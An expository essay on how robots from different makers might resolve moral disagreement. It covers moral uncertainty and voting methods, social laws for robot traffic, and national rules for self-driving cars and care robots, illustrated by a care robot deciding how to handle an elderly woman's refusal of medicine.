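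Robots that start with the same probabilities for each moral view might not keep them. Ecoffet and Lehman hope that machines will one day revise their own probabilities through experience. Two identical robots might then come to treat the same refusal differently if one worked with frail patients and the other with healthy ones.

### Theories that do not fit on one scale

The medicine example also assumes that a point of welfare is worth the same as a point of autonomy, but neither theory provides a basis for this. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many theories let us, at most, compare the size of one difference in choiceworthiness with another. Doubling all of such a theory's scores doesn't change what it recommends, just as converting a journey's distance from miles to kilometres doesn't make the journey longer.

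Doubling the autonomy scores to −10, −2 and 0 does change the robot's choices under expected choiceworthiness. The robot then accepts her refusal whenever *p* is below 1/2 and tells a relative only when *p* is above 2/3. For a designer with a *p* of 0.55, it would tell a relative with the original scores but give a reminder with the doubled ones. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point with a theory measured in "micro-utils", whose huge numbers would give it undue influence.

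Some theories have no scores to multiply because they only rank the options. A theory might rank accepting above reminding, and reminding above telling, without specifying how much better each is. Bogosian favoured an approach developed by MacAskill, which treats theories like voters whose votes count in proportion to their probabilities. One version is the Borda count, in which each theory gives 2 points to its best option, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. Telling then gets 2*p* points, accepting gets 2(1 − *p*), and reminding always gets 1. The robot tells when *p* is above 1/2 and accepts when it is below, so reminding never wins outright. Voting works without scores, but it ignores how much better one option is than another, which is the information that made reminding a good compromise.

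Another reply, called variance normalisation, is to keep the scores but rescale them so that each theory's scores have the same spread. In the medicine example, the robot then changes its behaviour at about 0.37 and 0.54 instead of 1/3 and 1/2. Doubling one theory's scores no longer changes what the robot does.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared two such methods by training a program on simple trolley problems. In the first, which they call Nash voting, each theory gets a fixed number of votes to use across a series of decisions. When there was only one decision, the more probable theory always won, no matter how many people were on the track. In a harder version, the program could push one large man in front of the trolley, switch it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Pushing was best under utilitarianism and doing nothing was best under deontology, while switching was a tolerable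 second choice under both. Nash voting almost never chose switching, but the second method, based on variance normalisation, did so provided the two theories had similar probabilities.

Variance normalisation failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that would harm a huge number of people. This was never the best option under either theory, but adding it often changed the program's decision from switching the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday's score under utilitarianism was so low that rescaling squeezed the theory's other scores together, which reduced the theory's influence on the choice between the other options.

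The same thing could happen to a reminder robot. If *p* is 0.6, rescaling leads the robot to tell a relative. Suppose a newer model can also lock the woman's front door, which the welfare theory scores at −30 and the autonomy theory at −10. When the scores for all four options are rescaled, the newer model accepts her refusal. Two robots with identical moral programming would therefore treat her differently because one has an extra ability, even though it would never use it.

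A better formula may not fix this. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no voting rule without an element of chance can meet three desirable conditions at once. The rule must never choose an option that every voter likes less than another available one, adding a losing option must not change the winner, and no single voter may dictate the result. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that designers have to decide which flaw would do the least damage in a particular setting.

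Even when everyone agrees on a scale, a theory with extreme scores can determine the robot's choice despite being very unlikely. Suppose a designer gives the welfare theory a probability of 0.6, the autonomy theory 0.39, and a third theory 0.01. Under the third theory, telling a relative is a monstrous betrayal that scores −1,000, while reminding and accepting score equally. The robot would tell the relative if it weighed only the first two theories. Adding the third lowers the score for telling to about −8, compared with about 0.8 for reminding, so a theory that the designer is 99% sure is false changes the robot's choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Rescaling prevents it here, but if a theory is right that one of the options is monstrous, rescaling may understate how bad that option is.

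Absolute duties fit this approach particularly badly. If a theory treats an informed refusal as final, a designer could give telling a score of minus infinity, but then the robot could never tell, even if the theory had only the slightest probability of being true. Any finite score misrepresents the theory, because it implies that enough welfare could justify breaking the duty. Boddington and colleagues suspected that the approach suits consequentialists, who are used to compromise, better than people with absolutist views.

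People can also be unsure which of these methods to use. Sepielli (2018) lists this among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty, because choosing a method could require another uncertain method, and so on forever. Bogosian accepted that there would be some errors but saw no alternative. Boddington and colleagues replied that keeping a human involved in the decision is a familiar alternative. That would work for a reminder robot that has hours to decide, but the human would also bring a moral view.

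### Recent planners

Some newer systems don't assign probabilities to moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for situations where both the right theory and the results of each action are uncertain. Stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. Two theories can be ranked in only three ways, so companies might find it easier to agree on a ranking than on an exact probability. If their stakeholders chose different rankings, their robots would still weigh the theories differently.

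The planner uses a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised. It evaluates each action in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts as regrettable if it violates a moral theory and another action would have avoided the violation and was less likely to cause one. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of a regrettable outcome. For example, a company could make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. It would regret making the beauty product because it passed up the chance to save lives, but it would not regret failed research because it knew the risk when it chose.

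Kolker and colleagues' test case is a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour without insulin, so he has a 16% chance of lasting until then. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death scores −10, the expected score is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian would therefore steal, but a duty against theft would forbid it. The planner's results depend on how the stakeholders rank these views, and designers disagree about that ranking.

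In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) describes another system, by Dubey and colleagues, that rates every possible action from five moral perspectives, gives a short reason for each rating, and chooses the action that completes the task with the best combined score. Yaacov objects that it does not check whether the task itself is acceptable. An earlier system by Dognin and colleagues writes a recommendation from each of several perspectives and merges them, using weights learned from similar situations. Yaacov argues that these weights can be badly wrong if the system has misunderstood the situation. The woman may be refusing her tablets because they make her dizzy, for example, so the robot should ask her why before weighing her health against her autonomy.

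Yaacov also rejects Bogosian's starting point. He thinks several moral views can be right about the same case, so disagreement is more than doubt about which theory is true. In his example, a care robot's patient, a man with severe cognitive impairment, is resisting essential treatment and endangering people nearby. Drawing on several theories, the robot gives him a minimal sedative, guides him gently and reassures him.

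This dispute may make little difference to what robots do. Robinson compares someone who thinks food should be both healthy and delicious with someone who thinks only one of these matters but isn't sure which. Each will choose meals that do well on both counts.

### Voting over people's judgements

Designers can also skip moral theories and combine people's judgements about cases. The best-known early attempt is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). In this method, people compare pairs of outcomes, and a program learns a model of each person's preferences. A second program combines these models into one. When a machine faces a dilemma, it uses the combined model to work out which option those people would choose by vote.

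Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from about 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website. They intended it only for crashes in which no technical fix or legal rule settled what the car should do. To check this averaged model, they compared its choices with votes among individual models sampled from the crowd. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures show that averaging the voters lost little, but the voters could still be wrong, and the models could describe them poorly because each person had made only about 14 comparisons.

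*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, who helped create the Moral Machine, said it was meant only to describe people's preferences. A machine's ability to follow those preferences does not make them a guide to what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions, which need not be ethical. The Moral Machine website also had no questions about race or ethnicity. Leaving them out was probably wise, but it was an ethical choice that the designers made without input from voters.

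The method may suit smaller groups better. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work well. Many compared as many as 100 pairs of organisations, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A care home could consult residents, relatives and staff about its robots in a similar way.

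Even three well-informed voters can leave a robot without an answer. Suppose the daughter, a nurse and the woman herself rank the robot's options like this:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Tell | Remind | Accept |
| Nurse | Remind | Accept | Tell |
| Woman | Accept | Tell | Remind |

The woman would like to be left alone, but she would rather have a call from her daughter than be nagged by a machine. The daughter and the woman prefer telling to reminding, the daughter and the nurse prefer reminding to accepting, and the nurse and the woman prefer accepting to telling. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the robot does, two of the three people would prefer something else.

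A company could break the circle by holding the votes in a fixed order. If it puts telling against reminding first and then puts the winner against accepting, the robot accepts. If it starts with reminding against accepting, the robot tells. If it starts with accepting against telling, the robot reminds. Three companies could therefore consult the same three people, count the votes correctly and still build robots that behave differently, because each held the votes in a different order.

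Noothigattu and colleagues avoid such circles by giving every option a single average score. They prove that, with their type of model, all the common voting rules choose the option with the highest score. But the average requires putting different people's preferences on one scale, which is as hard to justify as doing the same for moral theories.

In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum concludes that society has no single combined ethical view for a machine to follow. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them, and different decisions can lead to very different machines. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he warns that people could try to change the result by changing the society whose views are used, in the worst case through genocide.

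Different methods of combining moral views can favour different plans, and how often they do depends on the cases tested. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared adding up the benefits to different groups with multiplying them. One scenario involved three equal groups and several plans for cutting the cost of a medical visit. One plan saved two groups 101 dollars each and the third group 1 dollar, while another saved every group 51 dollars. Adding favours the first plan, by 203 to 153, while multiplying favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201. The two methods disagreed in fewer than 1% of scenarios when the study used only the values 1, 51 and 101, but in about 17% when it drew values at random from 1 to 101. Where the methods disagreed, people strongly preferred the result of multiplying.

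Multiplying might also make robots more alike, because it favours options that no theory rates as terrible. In the medicine example, a designer could shift the scores so that each theory gives its worst option 1 point, then raise each score to the power of its theory's probability before multiplying. Reminding then wins whenever *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.65. Designers with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 would both build robots that remind her, whereas if they added the scores, one would build a robot that accepts and the other a robot that tells. The range would change if the worst option got 10 points instead of 1, so companies would have to agree on that number as well.

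A good argument for voting, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote from an earlier paper, is that combining many people's views may cancel out their individual moral mistakes. But like variety among companies, voting does not protect against mistakes that most people share, such as undervaluing the privacy of old people.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers cannot avoid ethics by combining people's views, because this only moves the moral choices into the procedure, where they are harder to see. Their example is a program that decides whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Leaving it up has two points in its favour, since it is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, since it shows a naked child. Removing it has one point for and one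 against. If the program permits any option with at least two points in its favour, the photograph stays. If one point against is enough to rule an option out, the program can neither keep nor remove the photograph. With the same facts and values, the result depends on a rule that an engineer might consider a technical detail.

Baum and Slavkovik want designers to keep combining views, but to make their assumptions explicit and open to challenge, and to leave some decisions out of the vote. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that each person should have the final say over certain matters, though he also proved that no voting rule can always guarantee this and still respect unanimous preferences. Baum and Slavkovik apply the idea to household robots, which may need to reflect one user's morals rather than the public's. If the woman has the final say about her own tablets, the circle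 of majorities disappears, and the robot accepts her refusal.

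## Common rules that do not need moral agreement

Drivers in Britain keep left and drivers in France keep right, and nobody thinks either country has made a moral mistake. Each country has a coordination rule, which works because everyone follows the same one, whatever its moral merit. People who disagree about morality can all want such a rule, because a clash between their own rules may be worse for each of them than a shared rule they consider second best.

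### Right of way in the covered walkway

When the two delivery robots block each other in the covered walkway, robot A's designer gives priority to the more urgent delivery, and robot B's designer gives priority to whichever robot arrived first. Suppose the city tells both companies that the northbound robot always goes first. Neither designer thinks compass directions matter morally.

This comparison covers only encounters in which one robot carries medicine and the other carries noodles, and it assumes that cargo, direction and order of arrival are unrelated. As before, a robot that lets the other through loses 10 seconds, two robots that both yield lose 60 seconds each, and two that both go lose 120 seconds each. Designer A thinks each second of delay is ten times as bad for medicine as for noodles. Designer B counts only the time lost by the robot that arrived first. The table gives the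 average loss per encounter, as each designer counts it.

| Rule | Designer A's count | Designer B's count |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots follow urgency | 10 | 5 |
| Both robots follow the queue | 55 | 0 |
| The northbound robot goes first | 55 | 5 |
| Each robot keeps its own rule | 500 | 45 |

Each designer prefers their own rule, but both would much rather have the northbound rule than a clash. They can program the northbound rule without changing their minds about urgency or fairness.

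On these figures, each designer would do at least as well under the rival company's rule as under the northbound rule. The northbound rule's advantages are practical. Any robot can detect which way it is heading, whereas a company could label all its deliveries urgent. The companies can also adopt the northbound rule without either conceding that its rival was right.

A designer who thinks nothing should ever delay medicine would still object. Traffic law handles a similar conviction by giving ambulances priority. A city could likewise exempt emergency deliveries, provided every make of robot recognised the exemption.

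### Social laws for machines

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) developed this idea in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. One of their examples was a Stanford project that aimed to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could in theory control all the robots, but would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, everyone could program freely, and the robots could resolve conflicts as they arose by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. With enough robots, the controller would get more requests than it could handle, or the robots would have to negotiate at every step.

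Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed an intermediate approach called a social law, which is a set of constraints that designers fix in advance. Each programmer obeys the constraints and can rely on the others to do the same. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid meeting head-on without negotiating.

They then proved what such laws can guarantee on an idealised grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Their first law is for robots that cannot sense each other. The robots all follow one snaking route through every square, so they never collide. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot might need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it.

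The second law assumes that a robot can detect others one square away. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid. Traffic moves right on odd rows, left on even rows, down odd columns and up even columns. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and a robot travelling along a column wins any tie. More complicated rules govern the blocks between the streets. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n* steps. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes about three times as long, but robots never collide, and each still chooses its own destinations and plans its own route.

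The details of a social law matter. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple versions of familiar rules, such as giving way to a robot coming from the right, quickly lead to deadlock. If four robots reach a crossroads at the same moment, each has another on its right, so all four wait.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law specifies which actions are forbidden and under what conditions. A useful law lets every robot reach its goals whatever the others do, as long as they all obey it. Robots obstruct each other if the law has too few constraints and cannot do their jobs if it has too many. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case, but Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions that make the problem much easier.

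The guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law, and the grid they cover has no pedestrians. Some laws need little enforcement. For example, a robot that keeps left where all the others keep right will get stuck. But a robot that jumps the queue at a junction gains time if the others brake for it, so somebody has to check that robots wait their turn.

### Certifying cooperative robots

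Loke proposes such a check in *Designed to Cooperate*. Before a robot could operate in public, it would have to earn a certificate showing that it was "pro-social and cooperative". It would try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if that caused problems. A certified delivery robot and a cleaning robot would make way for each other. Robots of different makes would go in single file through a narrow stretch of pavement to leave room for pedestrians, even if this slowed the robots down. They would warn each other about hazards and help a robot that had broken down.

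Loke suggests testing for this much as people have proposed testing self-driving cars, with simulations and a kind of driving test. A city could also run a platform from which robots download its "cooperation rules", so a robot from abroad would learn the local customs when it arrived.

A tester could find out whether two makes of robot can get past each other in a narrow passage without needing a moral theory. The same test would catch standoffs between identical robots, and such standoffs have been common in the street. Loke accepts that no set of tests can anticipate every situation. A mistake in downloaded rules could also affect every make of robot in the city at once.

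Some of Loke's examples go beyond coordination. Moving in single file slows each robot by a few seconds and benefits everybody. But stopping to help a competitor's broken-down robot delays a customer's dinner for the sake of a rival, and companies could reasonably disagree about how much help they owe each other. Whoever wrote the test for a "pro-social" robot would have to settle that partly moral question.

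### What right-of-way rules cannot settle

In the walkway, both designers care more about having the same rule than about which rule it is. They don't share that interest when a robot must decide whether to tell the woman's daughter about a missed dose. A company that thinks telling is a betrayal would object just as much if every other robot told too. The same is true when a care robot must decide whether to override a refusal of treatment, or when a warehouse robot must decide whether to report the employer that owns it for a safety breach.

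A common rule would still be somewhat useful in these cases, because people could predict what an unfamiliar robot would do. But some of them would have to live with a rule they thought was wrong, not merely second best, and they would need a better reason than convenience to accept it.

### Driverless cars as a political problem

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) makes four criticisms of using trolley cases to think about self-driving cars. One is that they seem to demand a moral answer when the problem calls for a political one. In his view, moral philosophy is about how individuals should act, and political philosophy is about how people should live together when they disagree. A driver who swerves is making a decision in a single emergency, while a company that programs 100,000 cars to swerve is doing something closer to making public policy.

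Himmelreich also wants more attention paid to ordinary traffic. Suppose a self-driving car has to pass a row of parked vans that might hide a child. Driving more slowly makes the street safer but delays everyone behind it, and a fleet repeats that trade-off thousands of times a day. The choice of speed matters even when nobody dies, and people who agree about trolley problems could still disagree about it.

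Himmelreich's *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) criticises two common ways of deciding how self-driving cars should behave. One is to deduce the answer from a moral theory, and the other is to expect social science, such as surveys of public opinion, to supply a complete answer. He argues that both neglect the fact that people make these decisions together. Political philosophy adds three concerns: pluralism, agency and legitimacy. For the reminder robot, pluralism would mean looking for an arrangement that people with different values can live under, and agency would mean asking how much control the woman keeps over her own life. Legitimacy concerns who has the authority to decide.

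Most countries have legislatures and courts whose decisions people usually accept even when they lose, and moral philosophy has nothing comparable. One objection to relying on politics is that it only moves the disagreement, since people also dispute who should have a vote and which decisions belong to the state. The objection is stronger where people do not accept their government's authority, and stronger still for robots sold across borders, because no world legislature exists.

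Political decisions are also slow, and designers have to make choices in the meantime. A legislature, like a referendum, can be wrong. If voters worried about the cost of hospital care, a parliament might require care robots to report everything that elderly people eat, drink and refuse. Himmelreich's approach therefore needs some limit on what a majority may decide.

### Human rights as common ground

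Human rights are an obvious candidate for that limit. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers them as a possible basis for the values of AI systems in general. He denies that the task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, its supporters could not expect evidence and argument to persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.

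Gabriel sees the same difficulty with machines that assign probabilities to moral theories. Someone who uses that method still has to justify the probabilities to people who would reasonably choose different ones.

Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could agree on for AI while still disagreeing about everything else. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic, a utilitarian and a Confucian might all accept a rule against torture, each for their own reasons. Gabriel thinks it makes sense to start with the principles of justice that a particular society endorses, as Americans did when they criticised parole algorithms for violating their society's standards of fairness. But societies' ideas of justice differ, and some practices with wide local support are oppressive. He does not accept that whoever governs a territory may decide how people use AI there,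 so he looks for more global principles.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues for human rights on similar grounds. Nations base their protections on different religious, ethical or political ideas, but the protections largely overlap. The paper favors human rights because countries might agree on them, whereas broader values differ greatly between and within countries. It makes no moral argument for human rights over other values.

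The paper also raises the objection that the overlap may be too small to rely on. The reminder robot is a good test of this objection. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people against "arbitrary interference" with their privacy and includes medical care in the right to an adequate standard of living. Streaming video of the woman to her daughter without her knowledge looks like a clear interference with her privacy. Her right to medical care gives her a claim to the tablets but does not oblige her to take them, so it hardly supports a robot that presses her. Human rights therefore count against the streaming, which is the worst thing the lecturing robot does, but leave open whether a robot may remind her four times or call her doctor after ten missed doses.

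Another objection is that people can agree on a right because its wording is vague. Two governments that both accept a right to privacy may disagree about what makes an interference "arbitrary", which is much the same dispute that divided the two robot companies. Human rights law also mainly binds governments, so it constrains a robot maker only if a government passes laws or a court applies the rights to companies. Human rights can probably set outer limits for robots, but someone still has to write the specific rules within those limits.

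### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

Germany tried to write such rules for cars. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which set out 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a member of Daimler's management board, Volkswagen's head of research and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. They could produce one list without first agreeing on a moral theory.

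Some of the rules leave designers little freedom. One bans choosing between victims by age or other personal features. Another requires a car to accept damage to property or injury to animals if this prevents injury to people. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not, which seems to rule out programming a car to save its passenger by hitting a bystander. The commission also thought licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

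Other rules leave important choices to the manufacturer. Under the ninth rule, offsetting victims against one another is forbidden, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One company could conclude that its car may steer towards one person to avoid five, while another concludes that its car may only brake. According to the eighth rule, nobody can program a choice between two human lives in a way that is ethically beyond question. Even if this is true, the car's program will still determine what the car does in such a situation.

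The rule on data lets "vehicle keepers and vehicle users" decide whether to pass on the data a car generates, but does not settle what happens if they disagree. The same gap would matter at home, where a daughter who owned a reminder robot and a mother who used it could both appeal to such a rule.

The commission also saw an ethical problem in putting all cars under central control if total surveillance or manipulation could not be safely ruled out. It recommended that a neutral body collect relevant traffic scenarios and use them to develop common standards and acceptance tests. An authority could then test different makers' cars on the same scenarios and compare how they behaved.

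The law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017) that the government adopted an action plan that August to implement the rules. A 2021 change to the Road Traffic Act made some of them binding for autonomous vehicles, including the priority of human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

### European law and technical standards

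The European Union has no comparable list of moral rules for robots. Its Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, is mainly about safety. Manufacturers must assess the hazards of a machine before they sell it, including foreseeable hazards from behaviour that changes as the machine learns. They must also consider the psychological stress that sharing a space with the machine may cause. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

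These requirements could make a care robot less frightening and easier to predict. But the regulation does not settle whether a robot should call someone's daughter because they missed a tablet, even if the robot clearly explains beforehand what it is going to do and why.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to moral questions. It bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. People must be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A companion robot that persuaded a lonely man to stop seeing his friends might break the law if the harm to him was serious enough, but one that only lectured the woman about her blood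 pressure almost certainly would not.

Technical standards deal with narrower problems. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014, gives safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. A company can use the standard to reduce the risk that its robot will crush a hand or tip over. A robot that brings the woman her tablet safely can meet the standard whether or not it reports her for leaving it on the table.

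IEEE 7000, a standard for ethical design published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, describes a process in which a company identifies the people a product will affect, finds out what they value, ranks those values and turns them into design requirements that others can trace. It does not prescribe the ranking, so two companies could follow every step and still build one robot that tells the daughter and another that keeps quiet. The process would at least leave a record showing outsiders that somebody had considered her privacy and what they decided. A related standard, IEEE 7007, provides a common vocabulary for describing ethics in robots, which helps engineers compare designs but gives no rule for choosing between them.

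### City permits

Cities have more direct power over delivery robots, because they can keep them off the pavement. *Designed to Cooperate* notes that San Francisco restricted them severely in 2017. The city's ordinance limited each company to testing three robots, and the whole city to nine. The robots could go no faster than three miles an hour, a human operator had to stay close by, and pedestrians had the right of way. Glendale's trial is more generous and allows up to 30 robots for each operator.

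Permits like these determine how many robots share the pavement, how fast they go and whether people or robots have priority. They address the complaint of the Chicago resident whose family had to get out of a robot's way. The maker usually still decides how a robot treats one pedestrian compared with another, such as whether it lets a man on crutches pass before a woman running for a bus. A city could add a rule about that, but it would probably achieve more by requiring robots to stop for everybody.

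### China's planned standard for humanoids

China is preparing the most detailed of these rules for robots at home but has not written them yet. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry put forward a proposal to develop a standard for public comment, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), though some reports describe the proposal as a draft standard. The standard is one of nine planned mandatory standards, and the ministry has allowed 18 months to write it, as ABC Color reports in *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The public had until 9 December to comment.

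Besides the rules on identification, intimate contact and emotional dependence, the proposal would let users turn off a humanoid's emotional mode with one touch. The robot would need informed consent to handle personal data and would have to protect privacy automatically in private settings. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody could alter, to help people find out who is to blame. The ministry also thinks companies should not put basic companionship behind a paywall, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026).

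The industry had already begun to regulate itself. In July two trade bodies issued an initiative on companion humanoids, days after UBTech unveiled a lifelike model that it says can recognise more than 20 emotions. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that the company had more than 13,000 advance orders and insisted that its robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". UBTech's role in writing the mandatory standard brings in practical knowledge, but it also gives a company that sells robots some influence over what counts as "excessive" companionship.

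According to Global Times, the science ministry's November guidelines also require that humans be able to stop a robot at any time and that developers of companion robots give users a way to end the relationship. Developers of highly autonomous robots must specify when a human has to confirm a decision.

Even a finished standard would leave hard choices to designers unless its writers defined the main terms precisely. A company would have to decide when the comfort a widow takes from a robot becomes dependence. The consent rule would probably stop a reminder robot from secretly streaming video to a daughter, but only if the rule required consent from the woman who lives with the robot rather than the daughter who bought it.

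### From companies to countries

If each government writes its own rules, robots will differ less between companies and more between countries. The proposal would allow a companion robot in a Chinese home to read its owner's emotions, as long as it had an off switch and did not encourage dependence. An employer in the EU who used the same robot to read a warehouse worker's emotions would break the AI Act, unless it was for medical or safety reasons. A self-driving car in Germany must ignore the age of the people it might hit, but other countries need not adopt that rule, and voters who strongly prefer to spare the young might oppose it.

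Differences between countries are in some respects easier to live with than differences between companies. A robot in Berlin will never meet one in Shanghai, and a company can load different rules into the same machine for each market, just as manufacturers already build cars for both sides of the road. People who dislike the rules can also complain to a government, which is better than working out which company owns a robot.

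City rules are more likely to cause trouble because delivery robots can cross from one city into the next. If one city gives priority to the robot that arrived first and its neighbour gives priority to northbound robots, every robot near the boundary needs precise location data to follow the right rule. State or national rules would therefore suit right of way better, while cities could still set the number of robots allowed on their own pavements.

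National rules also do not resolve Gabriel's worry about oppressive practices. A government could require every company's care robots to report political conversations. This would remove the differences between companies, but it would violate privacy much more seriously than anything the reminder robot's designers had in mind.

### Robots with little discretion

Another way to avoid moral divergence is to keep robots out of roles that require moral competence and an understanding of the social situation. Sharkey sees some value in continuing to try to build robots that behave ethically, but thinks keeping them out of such roles is more responsible given the poor state of machine ethics. The systems researchers had built worked only in narrow settings, and their behaviour often had more to do with safety than with ethics. A robot that had to decide which children in a classroom deserved punishment,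 or which of an old man's activities to prevent, would need to do far more than these systems could.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents are unconvincing, a case that Formosa and Ryan set out in order to answer. A lift door can hurt people, but the lift needs a sensor that stops the door closing on them, not the ability to reason about morality. If every machine that could harm someone needed moral reasoning, toasters would need it too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also point to Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and advises the operator whether a caller may be at risk of a heart attack. Corti works in a morally important setting, but a human makes the decision.

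One objection to building moral machines is that people cannot all agree on which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about much of morality, including broad principles of medical ethics, and that people make decisions all the time without settling the rest. In an emergency, a self-driving car has to act before anyone can be consulted. Disagreement makes it harder to know how to build a moral machine, but Formosa and Ryan do not consider it a reason to build none.

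Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They identify three situations in which safety is not enough:

- A robot could prevent harm by acting, as when someone falls into a river. A merely safe robot would not push anyone in, but it would not help them out either.
- A robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage robot would if there was not enough medicine for everyone.
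- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot built only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always took her medicine, even if she had freely refused it.

Even then, they think a robot needs moral reasoning only if leaving the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unsuitable. This condition brings the two sides closer than their conclusions suggest. A car about to crash clearly meets it. A reminder robot usually has hours to consult a person, so Sharkey's caution seems right for most missed tablets, even though refused medicine is one of Formosa and Ryan's main examples. They also accept the worry that people who hand moral work to machines may lose the skill of doing it themselves, which is a reason to use such robots sparingly.

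Limiting a robot's discretion does not by itself make different companies' robots behave alike, because their fixed routines can still conflict. The companies would also need a common rule and someone with the authority to make it.

Leaving the decision to a person can also settle the dispute without anyone noticing. If the robot asks a nurse whether to accept the woman's refusal, it has already told the nurse that she refused.
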